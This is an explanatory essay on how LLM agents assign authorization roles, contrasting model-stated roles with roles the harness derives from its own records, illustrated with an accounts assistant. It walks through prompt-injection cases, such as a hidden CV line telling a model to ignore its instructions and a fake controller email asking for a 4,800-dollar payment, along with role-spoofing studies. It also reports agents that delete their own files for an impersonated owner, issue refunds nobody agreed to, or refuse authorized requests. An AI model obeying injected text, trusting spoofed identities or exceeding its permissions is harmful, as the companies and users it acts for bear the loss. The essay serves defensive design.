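# Code-derived and model-stated authorization roles in LLM agents

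## Roles, tool permissions and prompt injection

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to do things like read a mailbox, query a database, send a message or move money. Some of these calls can do damage, so the software needs a rule for which ones to allow. The rule often depends on a role, a label such as "reader" or "payer" that carries a set of permissions. The software can take the role from text the model has written or read, or derive it from facts the software recorded itself, such as who signed in and which job started the session. The choice matters most when an attacker wrote some of the text the model has read.

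An accounts assistant at a company with many suppliers might have three tools: `read_mail` opens messages in the supplier inbox, `lookup_invoice` fetches a record from the invoice database, and `pay` sends a bank transfer.

### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. Around it runs the harness, the ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same cycle for the Claude models. In the accounts assistant it goes like this:

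1. The harness builds the input. It joins the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model answers with a final message or with a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus arguments: `lookup_invoice`, say, with an invoice number.
3. The harness reads the call out of the answer and runs the matching function against the real database.
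4. The harness appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer input back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model produces a message without a tool call.

Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own". Between steps 2 and 3, a proposed payment is only data in the harness's memory, and the harness can still discard it.

That holds only for calls the harness runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees these calls after they have finished. In Codex, the sandbox (a set of limits on file and network access) covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Anyone who wants to check calls therefore has to know which program performs step 3 for each tool.

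Codex resends the whole conversation on every cycle, and once the text grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. Because the input can be replaced, a harness should keep its own log of the calls it ran if that record will be needed later.

### Message roles and authorization roles

The word "role" already has a meaning inside the model's input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives every message a role field with one of five values: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. The application sets the field and the model cannot change it, so a message role looks much like a security label.

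A message's role label is a weak safeguard against prompt injection, partly because it does not reliably show who wrote the text. OpenAI applies the "user" label to what end users type and also, as "a catch-all", to other data meant for the model. Codex inserts a user message that no person typed, giving the working directory and the shell. In Anthropic's loop, the harness returns tool results inside a user message, in a block that marks them as results. So a supplier's email can reach one vendor's model in a tool message and another's in a user message. Developers can also submit assistant messages that the model never generated.

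The ranking is also addressed to the model, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an instruction to put higher-authority text first when conflicts arise. Models can follow it most of the time, but nothing in the harness changes when they fail to. A message's role affects how much weight the model gives its text, but does not enable or disable the `pay` tool.

An authorization role does. The idea comes from role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized in 1992. Administrators had been keeping a separate list of permissions for every user, which is costly and easy to get wrong, as NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* recounts; NIST is the US standards institute. With roles, an administrator assigns permissions to "payer" once and then assigns people to "payer". NIST's *Role Based Access Control*, a set of answers to common questions, lists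 the three rules of the 1992 model:

- A subject (a person or a program acting for one) can perform an operation only with an active role.
- The subject must have authorization to hold that active role.
- The role must permit the operation.

The second rule is the one that agents make harder to enforce. Writing "payer" on a form does not make a clerk a payer; a record that the clerk does not control has to confirm the role. Meeting the rules is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a system can impose further conditions at the time of access, such as a limit on the amount.

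Role-based access control was developed around conventional software. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that it assumes code running under a role will behave as expected for that role. A payroll program with the role "payer" makes the payments its programmers wrote into it, but an agent chooses its calls while it runs, based on the text in its context. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives the example of a permission to read email, which lets an agent summarize meeting notes but equally lets it extract password reset links. An agent's role therefore limits the actions available to it but gives little indication of which ones it will take.

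### The enforcement point

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. Two of them address how tight that limit should be and where to apply it. Least privilege means that each program and each user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, so an assistant that summarizes mail should not have `pay`. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, even when it has approved the caller before.

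The enforcement point is where the check takes effect. NIST separates the component that computes a decision from the component that enforces it, but in a small system like the accounts assistant, both can run in the harness, between steps 2 and 3 of the loop.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that a prompt instruction never to pay anyone without approval can't replace the check. A model follows such an instruction only probabilistically, nobody can verify its compliance for every possible input, and the instruction leaves no audit evidence of a decision. They do consider model training a useful first filter before the real check, because it reduces the number of bad calls that models propose.

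*Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a formally verified core, is an example of the stricter arrangement. The application installs rules for an authenticated user's task, the agent proposes calls, and a monitor checks each call against the rules before it runs. The agent cannot change the rules or issue approvals, and the design aims to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. This protection depends heavily on the application, because the developer must describe every tool correctly and route every payment or message through the monitor.

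### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker does not need an account on the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model acts on them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview.

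David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article to warn against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making it impossible for the database to treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV. Filters and special training lower the success rate of attacks, but David C thinks it may never be possible to eliminate the vulnerability completely.

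Reading a hostile email does not in itself harm the bank account. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) therefore defines a violation at the point of execution. A call c_t consists of a tool τ_t and its arguments θ_t, and a violation occurs when c_t reaches the real tool without authority from either the user's request or the legitimate steps before it. A defense cannot simply keep everything the agent reads out of its later calls, because the accounts assistant has to run tools to find the amount and account number before it can pay an invoice.

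Security engineers knew of this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote statistics on its own use to a file, (SYSX)STAT, so staff gave it a licence to write anywhere in its home directory, SYSX. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL, and a user who had learned the name supplied it as the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

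The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since some users had good reason to write into SYSX and the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program "switch hats", but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct the output there.

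An agent that reads supplier mail is in the compiler's position, because it holds the company's authority to pay and takes names and amounts from strangers. Surapani and colleagues give an example similar to the accounts assistant. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. The bank's service can confirm who called, but it cannot detect that a line in an email prompted the call.

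Quarkslab, a security firm, built a small medical assistant to show the same flaw and its repair. The model could call a function that fetched a patient's history by patient number, and a user logged in as patient 1 got another patient's records by asking for them. A stricter system prompt stopped the direct request, but not a request for patient 2's records hidden in a comment in an HTML file. The repair was a few lines of code in the tool, which then took the patient number from the login session and refused any other. This was one home-made application running a small model from 2024, so the attacks are weak evidence of how easily a current model would be fooled. The repair does not depend on the model, because the tool returns only the logged-in patient's history, whatever number the model supplies.

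### Code-derived and model-stated roles

The two versions of Quarkslab's tool differ in where they get an identity. The same difference applies to roles.

A model-stated role is an authorization role that the system takes from model output or from text the model has read, such as a field in a tool call or a sentence in an email that the model repeats. A code-derived role is one that the host program computes from facts it observed itself, such as which account signed in, which job opened the session, and which calls have already run. If the harness parses the word "payer" out of the model's structured output, the role is still model-stated, because the word came from the model.

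Some agent runtimes in use rely on model-stated authority. In those that *SudoBench* (2026) examines, the model "makes every authorization decision alone", often without the information it needs to decide well.

Both terms are descriptive, and the research literature has not settled on names. Several neighbouring ideas go by other words:

- Provenance is the record of where a value or piece of text came from. The controller in *ToolFence* (2026) can label each argument of a call as coming from the user, from a named tool or from the model. A second language model then reads the labels and gives a verdict, so in that system code supplies the facts and a model still decides.
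- Lineage is the chain of steps behind a call. In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026), a call can inherit authorization only from earlier steps that the controller accepted and recorded. (MCP is a common protocol for connecting models to tools.) *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) sets a lineage record kept by the runtime against one written by the model, which was complete in only 69 percent of development cases.
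- Path-aware or path-based authorization looks at the sequence of reads and delegations before a call. Surapani and colleagues give the case of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where neither step is forbidden taken alone.
- Capabilities, in Hardy's sense, reappear in *AGENTCAP* (2026), which attaches authority to an unforgeable object for a specific permission and puts a deterministic gate between the agent and its tools.

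Provenance describes a value, lineage and path describe a history, and a capability is something a program holds. A code-derived role takes from all of them the requirement that software outside the model keep the evidence.

### One email, two designs

The accounts assistant has three entry points, and the company wants a different set of tools behind each.

| Entry point | How a session starts | Role | Tools |
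|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox summary | An employee asks for a digest of the supplier mail | reader | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice` |
| Payment request | A signed-in user with payment rights asks for a payment | payer | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay` |
| Nightly job | A scheduler starts a run that settles invoices staff have already approved | scheduled payer | `lookup_invoice`, `pay` |

An employee asks for the inbox summary. One of the messages comes from a supplier's address, but the sender claims to be the company's finance controller. The sender asks for 4,800 dollars to go to a new bank account before noon and claims to have cleared the assistant to act as payer. Suppose the model treats the message as genuine and proposes a call to `pay`.

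Both designs below use the same model, the same email and the same list of permissions. They differ in one line of the harness.

| | Role from the model's output | Role from the entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Line that sets the role | `role = call.args["acting_as"]` | `role = ROLES[session.entry_point]` |
| Who supplied the value | The model, after reading the email | The harness, when the employee opened the session |
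| Role in this session | payer | reader |
| Does the role include `pay`? | Yes | No |
| Result | The harness sends 4,800 dollars | The harness refuses the call |

The entry-point design would refuse the call just the same if the finance controller really had written the email.

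## What a role stated by the model can be used for

That refusal would sometimes be a mistake. If the controller did write the email and the invoice is due today, the entry-point design delays a legitimate payment. One argument for letting the model state which role applies is that its input includes the whole thread, so its output may reflect the reason for the request better than a three-row table can.

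The problem lies in what the statement depends on. Let *u* stand for the text from the company and its user, *a* for the text that outsiders wrote, and *M* for the model. One pass through the model produces both the proposed call *c* and the stated role *r*:

(*c*, *r*) = *M*(*u*, *a*)

The harness then allows *c* if the permissions of *r* include it. Whoever writes *a* can influence both *c* and *r*, as the false controller did by email. With a code-derived role, *r* = *g*(*s*), where *s* is the harness's own record, so *a* can affect only *c*. Asking a second model does not help much if it reads the same email.

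How serious this is depends on how well models keep track of who wrote which text.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model attributes to each token. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for different message roles and trained a simple classifier, a "role probe", to recover the tag from the activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. "Userness" is the probability that the model represents the token as part of a user message, and "Toolness" is the same for tool output.

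In four open-weight models, a user's message placed inside a tool result scored between 76 and 88 percent on Userness and below 20 percent on Toolness. If the tags worked as intended, its Userness score would be near zero.

The researchers then ran their probes on real attacks. An agent had to summarize a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets, along with text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Across 100 such attacks, the command averaged 51.1 percent Userness and 32.5 percent Toolness, although it had arrived entirely as tool output. The imitated reasoning averaged 84.1 percent on the probe for the model's own reasoning.

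An average of 51 percent suggests a mixed representation, and the degree of confusion was linked to attack success. In 1,000 further attempts on one model, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Attack success rose from 2 percent among the attempts with the lowest Userness to 70 percent among those with the highest. Variants that presented the command as the user's made up 24 percent of the attempts, but all of the top 5 percent by Userness. This is a problem for model-stated roles, because the email to the accounts assistant also works by declaring who is speaking.

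These findings mainly concern how a model represents text. The successful attacks did upload the file, but the agent had a shell and nothing checked its commands. An agent with only `read_mail` and `lookup_invoice` could confuse the roles just as badly and still be unable to make a payment. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 attempts used the smallest of them.

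### Role spoofing

Larger commercial models have the same weakness, at least under a stronger attack. Chat software separates messages with markers, which are special tokens that only the software can insert. If an email contains an imitation marker, the software splits it into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore always identify the true sender of a passage by reading the role beside the last genuine marker before it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether models do this, using tool results that combined imitation markers with text phrased like a user's request.

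A model may also refuse a planted instruction because it is harmful, whoever sent it. To separate this effect from that of the instruction's source, the researchers gave each model the same instructions from the user and from a tool result, on the office tasks of AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 percent of the instructions from the user and 29.7 percent of those from the tool. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 and 47.8 percent, respectively. Across six models, planted instructions succeeded at 63 to 104 percent of the rate for instructions from the user.

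In a simpler testbed with everyday tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which it succeeded 72.5 percent of the time. The attacker in the AgentDojo tests could put any characters into a tool result, so the attack would be weaker if the tool filtered its output.

Models seem to rely on a mixture of clues. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 tended toward the opposite pattern. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one of these tricks gave it little or no protection against the other. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training may eliminate this kind of spoofing, but they doubt that adding examples guarantees a robust method.

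One of their experiments comes close to a model-stated role. They asked models who had sent each part of a conversation. At first the answers reliably showed whether an injection had worked, because a model named the wrong sender exactly when it had been fooled. Then they added a line to the planted text about how to answer such questions. The injections still worked, but the models' answers no longer matched how they treated the text. Gemma 4 31B named the correct sender nearly every time, and Qwen3.5-27B did so for three quarters of the injections.

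A probe did better as a detector. It compares the model's internal classification of each token with the token's true role, which is always available to the serving software, and it separated clean from spoofed text almost perfectly. However, it cannot detect an injection that does not impersonate anyone.

### Verified users and spoofed owners

A user can also build up a false identity through ordinary conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) had a user tell five chat models that he or she was their developer. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to write a test to distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, and to grade the answers.

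- Claude declined, because it had no way to check the answers.
- ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would demonstrate knowledge and could not establish identity.
- Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 asked questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

The researchers had prepared the answers from public information and general engineering knowledge. No login, employee record or signature had entered the conversation.

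Qwen and Mistral then denied that the new status changed anything, including their tools, safety rules and access to private systems. Llama claimed to see its own runtime settings and deployment infrastructure, but parts of its description did not match the Windows machine it was running on. It still refused to give hostnames or keys. The denials are also model statements, so they are only weak evidence about permissions, and Abbas and Xu observed no tool calls that could have tested them. The danger would come from an application that stored the "verified" verdict and let its tools rely on it.

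*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had real access to email, file storage, a shell and accounts on the chat service Discord, with no restrictions on tool use. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. In the eighth case study, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's user ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate.

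The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no history there and inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that the researcher was its owner. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and reassigned administrative access.

Discord keeps a user's ID constant when the display name changes, so the agent could have checked the ID in both channels. It did so in only one because nothing outside the model required the check. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to apply it. A harness that compared the IDs before every privileged command would have refused in both channels. This single episode doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that mistaken identity can lead directly to deleted files.

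### The case for asking the model

Fixed rules have their own weakness, because someone has to write them before the work starts. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob. In a note planted in Alice's transaction list, Eve asks for the 1,500 dollars to go to her instead. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a rule about the tool cannot tell them apart unless someone has listed every legitimate payee. A model can tell them apart without such a list if it interprets Alice's request correctly.

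Rules that fix the plan early also block useful work. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defense that separates planning from untrusted data and uses code to restrict data flows, on three suites of open-ended tasks. An agent using CaMeL completed none of the tasks with either of two models, while an agent without a defense completed 31 to 69 percent, depending on the suite and model. Ma and colleagues developed a competing system, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The lower completion rate is plausible, because the right next step in an open-ended task often depends on what the agent has just read.

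The accounts assistant has the same problem. An employee reads the inbox summary, sees that a supplier's invoice is overdue and asks the assistant to pay it. The session's role is still reader because it began at the inbox entry point. The model can detect that the purpose has changed, and a harness can use that signal as long as code limits its effect. Three designs from 2026 do this in different ways.

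### Choosing from a fixed catalog

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes SKILDER, a server that sits between an agent and a company's tools. When a session starts, code fixes a catalog of roles that the session may use. The model reads the catalog, picks a role that suits the task and asks to "learn" it. The server then returns the role's instructions and unlocks its tools. The model can learn more roles later in the conversation and keeps the tools of earlier ones. The server refuses any role outside the catalog and any tool outside the learned roles.

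The server here treats the role stated by the model as a request. If *C* is the catalog and *P*(*r*) is the set of permissions of role *r*, the session's permissions can never exceed the union of *P*(*r*) over all *r* in *C*, and nothing the model reads can enlarge that union.

Six models each went through a scenario ten times in which a user got ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete user accounts, claiming a manager's verbal approval. With every tool available from the start, the agent executed a destructive call in 23 of 60 runs. With a SKILDER catalog that contained only the support role, it executed none. An arrangement of several specialist agents did equally well once code limited which specialists the session could reach, so the protection comes from the fixed limit and does not require SKILDER's procedure.

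The model can still make mistakes within the limit. In another scenario, a customer wanted a 1,200-dollar refund, but the role allowed at most 500 dollars per call, so the model should have escalated the request. No refund above 500 dollars went through, but in 9 of 60 runs the model issued a partial refund of 500 dollars that the customer had not agreed to. Preventing that would take a further rule, such as requiring a recorded approval. In a third scenario, company policy included a rule of this kind, requiring a ticket and two alternative offers before any refund. When the server enforced the order of steps, premature refunds fell from 5 of 30 runs to none.

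Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells SKILDER, and they tested a simulated authorization layer rather than the live product. The pressure in these scenarios came from users' messages, not from text planted in tool results. That should matter little for the limit itself, which does not depend on why the model makes a request. The extra steps made the agents somewhat less reliable. On ordinary tasks, they succeeded in 198 of 240 runs with SKILDER and 229 of 240 with a plain list of tools. The difference arose mostly because two of the six models had trouble with the procedure.

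Injected text could still lead the model to learn any role in the catalog and misuse it within its limits. If the catalog for the inbox session included "payer", the false controller's email would only have to get the model to learn that role and then call `pay`. To prevent this, the company would need to leave "payer" out and have the employee with the overdue invoice open a payment session.

### Proposing permissions before reading

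Another option is to use the model's judgment before it has seen anything an attacker wrote. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, do this with a system called PAuth. OAuth, the usual way to give an application access to an online account, grants a permission such as "transfer money" without specifying the amount or the recipient. PAuth derives both from the user's task:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it unnoticed.
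2. Each server involved has its own language model translate the text into a short program. This model sees the task and the descriptions of the tools, and has no access to mail or web pages.
3. Ordinary code extracts from the program the calls that this server should expect, with the source of each argument and any conditions.
4. When the agent makes a call, the server compares it with the expected one. Servers sign the values they return, so the agent cannot invent a balance or an invoice total.

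Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Chase expects a transfer of *b*/4 to the Citi account, where *b* is the balance signed by Citi and *b* > 1,000. If the balance is 1,200 dollars, a payment of 300 dollars goes through. A payment of 301 dollars, or of 300 dollars to someone else, does not match, so Chase asks the user about it.

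Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by referring them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without a referral when their text was fully specified, but only 71 did in their original wording, because the others left out a value or pointed to a file that contained it. The tests exercised the comparison of calls thoroughly, but they provide less evidence of how the translation would handle vague or complicated requests.

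Injected text can get back into the task through a file reference. The agent may read the file, write the value it finds into the task, highlight it and ask the user to sign the new version. An attacker who controls the file can choose that value, and the only remaining defense is that the user notices. PAuth assumes that the user carefully reviews every task.

PAuth also trusts each server to be truthful about its own data, including values the server looks up during the task. For "pay invoice 1043", the expected call would take the account number from the invoice database, whose signature proves that the number came from the record. If a clerk had earlier copied that number into the record from a fraudulent email, the payment would still match the expected call.

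The inbox summary is a simpler case because a request for a summary doesn't imply a payment. The call to pay 4,800 dollars would prompt a question to the employee, and the money would move only if the employee also believed the email and approved the payment.

### Classifying a call for a fixed policy

MetaPermit consults the model later, after the agent has read the untrusted content and proposed a call. The model describes the call by choosing values for five attributes from fixed lists. An ordered set of rules then turns those values into a decision. The first matching rule applies, and a final rule denies everything else, including incomplete answers. In the refund example, the model should find that sending money serves Alice's goal but that her request does not justify Eve as the recipient, and the rules then deny the call. The agent receives the reason for the denial and can try again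 with Bob's account.

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases with each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.5 percent to zero, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 62.4 to 50.1 percent. With MiniMax-M2.7, no malicious call ran under MetaPermit, and task completion fell from 62.8 to 53.9 percent. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 1.5 percent of attacks still got through.

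Low attack success can simply mean that the agent never proposed the malicious call. The researchers therefore gave 95 malicious calls directly to the classifying model, with a prompt that disclosed the attributes, disclosed the rule for allowing a call, and told the model which values to give.

| Attribute | Question for the model | Calls where the value changed from blocking to allowing |
|---|---|---|
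| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | 2.1% |
| `intent_clarity` | Is the user's goal clear? | 1.1% |
| `intent_risk` | Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | 16.8% |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the user's goal? | 0% |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the user's request justify the arguments? | 0% |

The policy allowed none of the 95 calls, because the two alignment attributes held. The risk rating was much easier to change, so a company that skipped human approval for every "low-risk" call would be relying on the weakest of the five attributes. The design bases the first two attributes on the user's request alone, which should prevent an attacker from changing them, but they changed in a few cases. The researchers had one model infer all five together, so the separation may have been incomplete, or the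 changes may have been due to chance.

This system often gives different results for identical inputs. When the researchers submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, all five attributes stayed the same for only 6 percent of the requests. The final decision to permit or refuse stayed the same for 42 percent, compared with 32 percent when a model made the decision directly.

Injected text can still affect the attributes, and this is hardest to handle when the user's request leaves a value open. For example, "Pay the Acme invoice" doesn't specify an account. If an attacker's email in the thread gives a new account, the model has to judge whether the request justifies using it after reading the attacker's explanation. Asking the model where it found the account number would only produce another statement that the injected text could affect.

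### Correct labels without enforcement

In all three designs, code makes the final check. *SudoBench* tests the opposite arrangement, in which the model receives correct authorization facts and nothing enforces them. It has 135 pairs of scenarios, and the scenarios in each pair differ only in one field supplied by the runtime. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client contact list to a colleague. A header above the memo names the author and gives the result of the runtime's identity check. The agent should send the list if the author is a verified colleague, but not if the author is an unverified outsider. Other pairs change the list of actions the session permits.

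A model passes only if it gets both halves right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The harness records the proposed calls without running them, which means the scores measure obedience and not access. The ten models produced these averages:

| Facts in the model's input | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
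| Verified source of each text | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Permitted actions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

The first row reproduces what the model gets in four agent runtimes that the benchmark's developers audited. One of them, IronClaw, keeps a stable user identifier internally but drops it before building the model's input.

Supplying the facts mainly helps models refuse unauthorized requests. With both kinds of information, the models refused 86 percent of these requests, up from 40 percent, while the share of authorized requests they completed stayed close to 62 percent. Even with full information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32 percent of unauthorized requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98 percent but completed only 33 to 61 percent of authorized requests. Models often wrongly refused requests because the data seemed sensitive, as with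 personnel files, even though the session's permissions covered it.

The labels in these scenarios were always correct, which a real harness cannot guarantee. They also appeared in the same input as the attacker's text. When the researchers placed false headers or permission grants inside a document, the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed them, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants.

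By calculation, a perfect check that blocks every unauthorized call would raise the share of pairs with both halves right to only 63 percent, because a check cannot make a model propose the calls it should. Labels in the input therefore remain useful even with a reliable check. They raised the share of authorized requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 32 to 60 percent.

If the answer depends on the session's permissions, the harness can make this check by looking them up, without consulting the model. But if it depends on who wrote the memo, the harness would have to identify which text led to the call, and a list of permissions does not show that.

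## Building a role from the observed execution path

The three-row table for the accounts assistant sets a session's role from its entry point alone. By the time the model proposes a payment, the harness has usually observed much more, such as which messages the model opened and which invoices it fetched. The role can depend on those facts too.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an execution path as a sequence of steps *P* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), each with a type, an input and an observed output. It defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed call and any facts that the organization's agents share. An ordinary permission table is the special case that uses only the identity and the type of call, so it cannot make a permission depend on what the agent has already done. The framework is conceptual and has no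 experiments behind it, but it shows what an entry-point table leaves out.

The omission matters more for agents than for older software, because two plans can reach the same goal but need very different authority. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent can draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. A fixed list of tools that covers the second plan gives the first more access than it needs.

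### The procedure

A company can build a path-based role in seven steps:

1. List the entry points and the workflow steps behind each one. The inbox summary opens messages, looks up the invoices they mention and writes a digest. The payment request finds an invoice, shows it to the user and pays it.
2. Choose facts that code can observe, such as who signed in, which tools have run and what they returned. Leave out anything the harness could learn only by asking the model, such as why it wants to make a payment.
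3. Bind the session to an authenticated person, or to a scheduler for the nightly job.
4. Rebuild each proposed call as a typed event, which is a record with fixed fields. The harness fills in the fields from its own facts and treats the model's output as a proposal.
5. Map the event to a role with a fixed function.
6. Check the role's permissions before the call runs.
7. Add the call to the path only if the check allowed it. Refused calls go into a separate audit log.

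It is easy to choose the wrong facts in step 2, because a value stored in the harness's memory can still come from the model. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns written business procedures into small programs and tracks the agent's position in them on a stack. The stack is ordinary software, but the model changes the position by calling a tool and also reports whether each check in the procedure passed. If the role depended on that position, an email that led the model to report a check as passed could change the role.

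Yu and colleagues use the position only for guidance. Their runtime shows the model the current part of the procedure and logs departures without blocking them, because users change their goals and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. On a set of bank tasks, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 86.4 to 92.8 percent but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 75.2 to 48.8 percent. To derive a role from the workflow step, the harness itself would have to advance the step, for example when `lookup_invoice` returns a record that staff have marked as approved.

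The function in step 5 should be deterministic. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, requires the same decision whenever the proposed action, policy and system state are the same. An auditor can then rerun an old decision and get the same answer, which was often not possible with MetaPermit's model-based classification. To avoid rereading the whole path each time, the engine can keep a few values, such as whether an approval has occurred, and update them after each step, as Kaptein and colleagues suggest. For the accounts assistant, the entry point, the user's rights and a flag for external mail would cover much of what the function needs.

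### Binding a session to a person

A login at the start of a session may not establish whose authority a later call carries, especially in a channel that several people share. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that ties every tool call to a recent message from a verified user. The gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds the policy and the users' keys.

1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the text, the time and a random number that the software uses only once.
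2. The gateway rejects the message if the signature is wrong, if the time is outside a window of 300 seconds, or if it has seen the random number before.
3. The first verified message ties the session to its sender. The gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
4. Each new verified message becomes the active one for a limited time. The agent's runtime must send that message's identifier with every tool call, and the gateway applies the sender's role.

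An email can claim that the finance controller approved a payment, but its author cannot produce the controller's signature. Kodathala tested this protection on nine attacks modeled on the *Agents of Chaos* incidents, including the fake Discord owner. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only each call's arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the real owner also needed, so a rule without identities had to allow or forbid it for both. The comparison is small, and Kodathala reimplemented the logic of the competing design instead of running the original.

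The signature identifies the last person to speak, who may not be the person whose text caused the call. The employee's request remains the active message while the model summarizes the inbox, so if the model obeys the false controller's email, the payment call reaches the gateway under the employee's identity. Kodathala acknowledges that identity binding cannot stop an injection that acts with the active user's own authority. An employee with payment rights would pass the identity check, so the role has to depend on the execution path as well as the person.

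Other rules can help in that case, but they can also block legitimate actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, restricting payments to a list of known payees stopped all seven calls that served the attacker. It also stopped a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 100 to 80 percent for both models tested.

### The call stack and the execution history

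A similar problem arose in programming languages when programs began to load code from the internet. A Java program could mix code from the local disk with code from an unknown website. Java therefore grouped classes into protection domains, as its documentation describes in *Access Control Mechanisms and Algorithms*. Each domain has a set of permissions that depends on where the code came from, who signed it and on whose behalf it runs.

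The runtime then needed a rule for code from one domain that calls code from another. Java and Microsoft's .NET used stack inspection. The call stack is the list of functions that have started and not yet returned. If *S*(*f*) is the set of permissions attached to function *f*, the permissions in force are

*D* = ∩ *S*(*f*), over every *f* now on the stack.

Untrusted code therefore gains no permissions by calling a trusted function, because the intersection includes the untrusted code's own small permission set. Trusted code can override this by explicitly asserting a permission.

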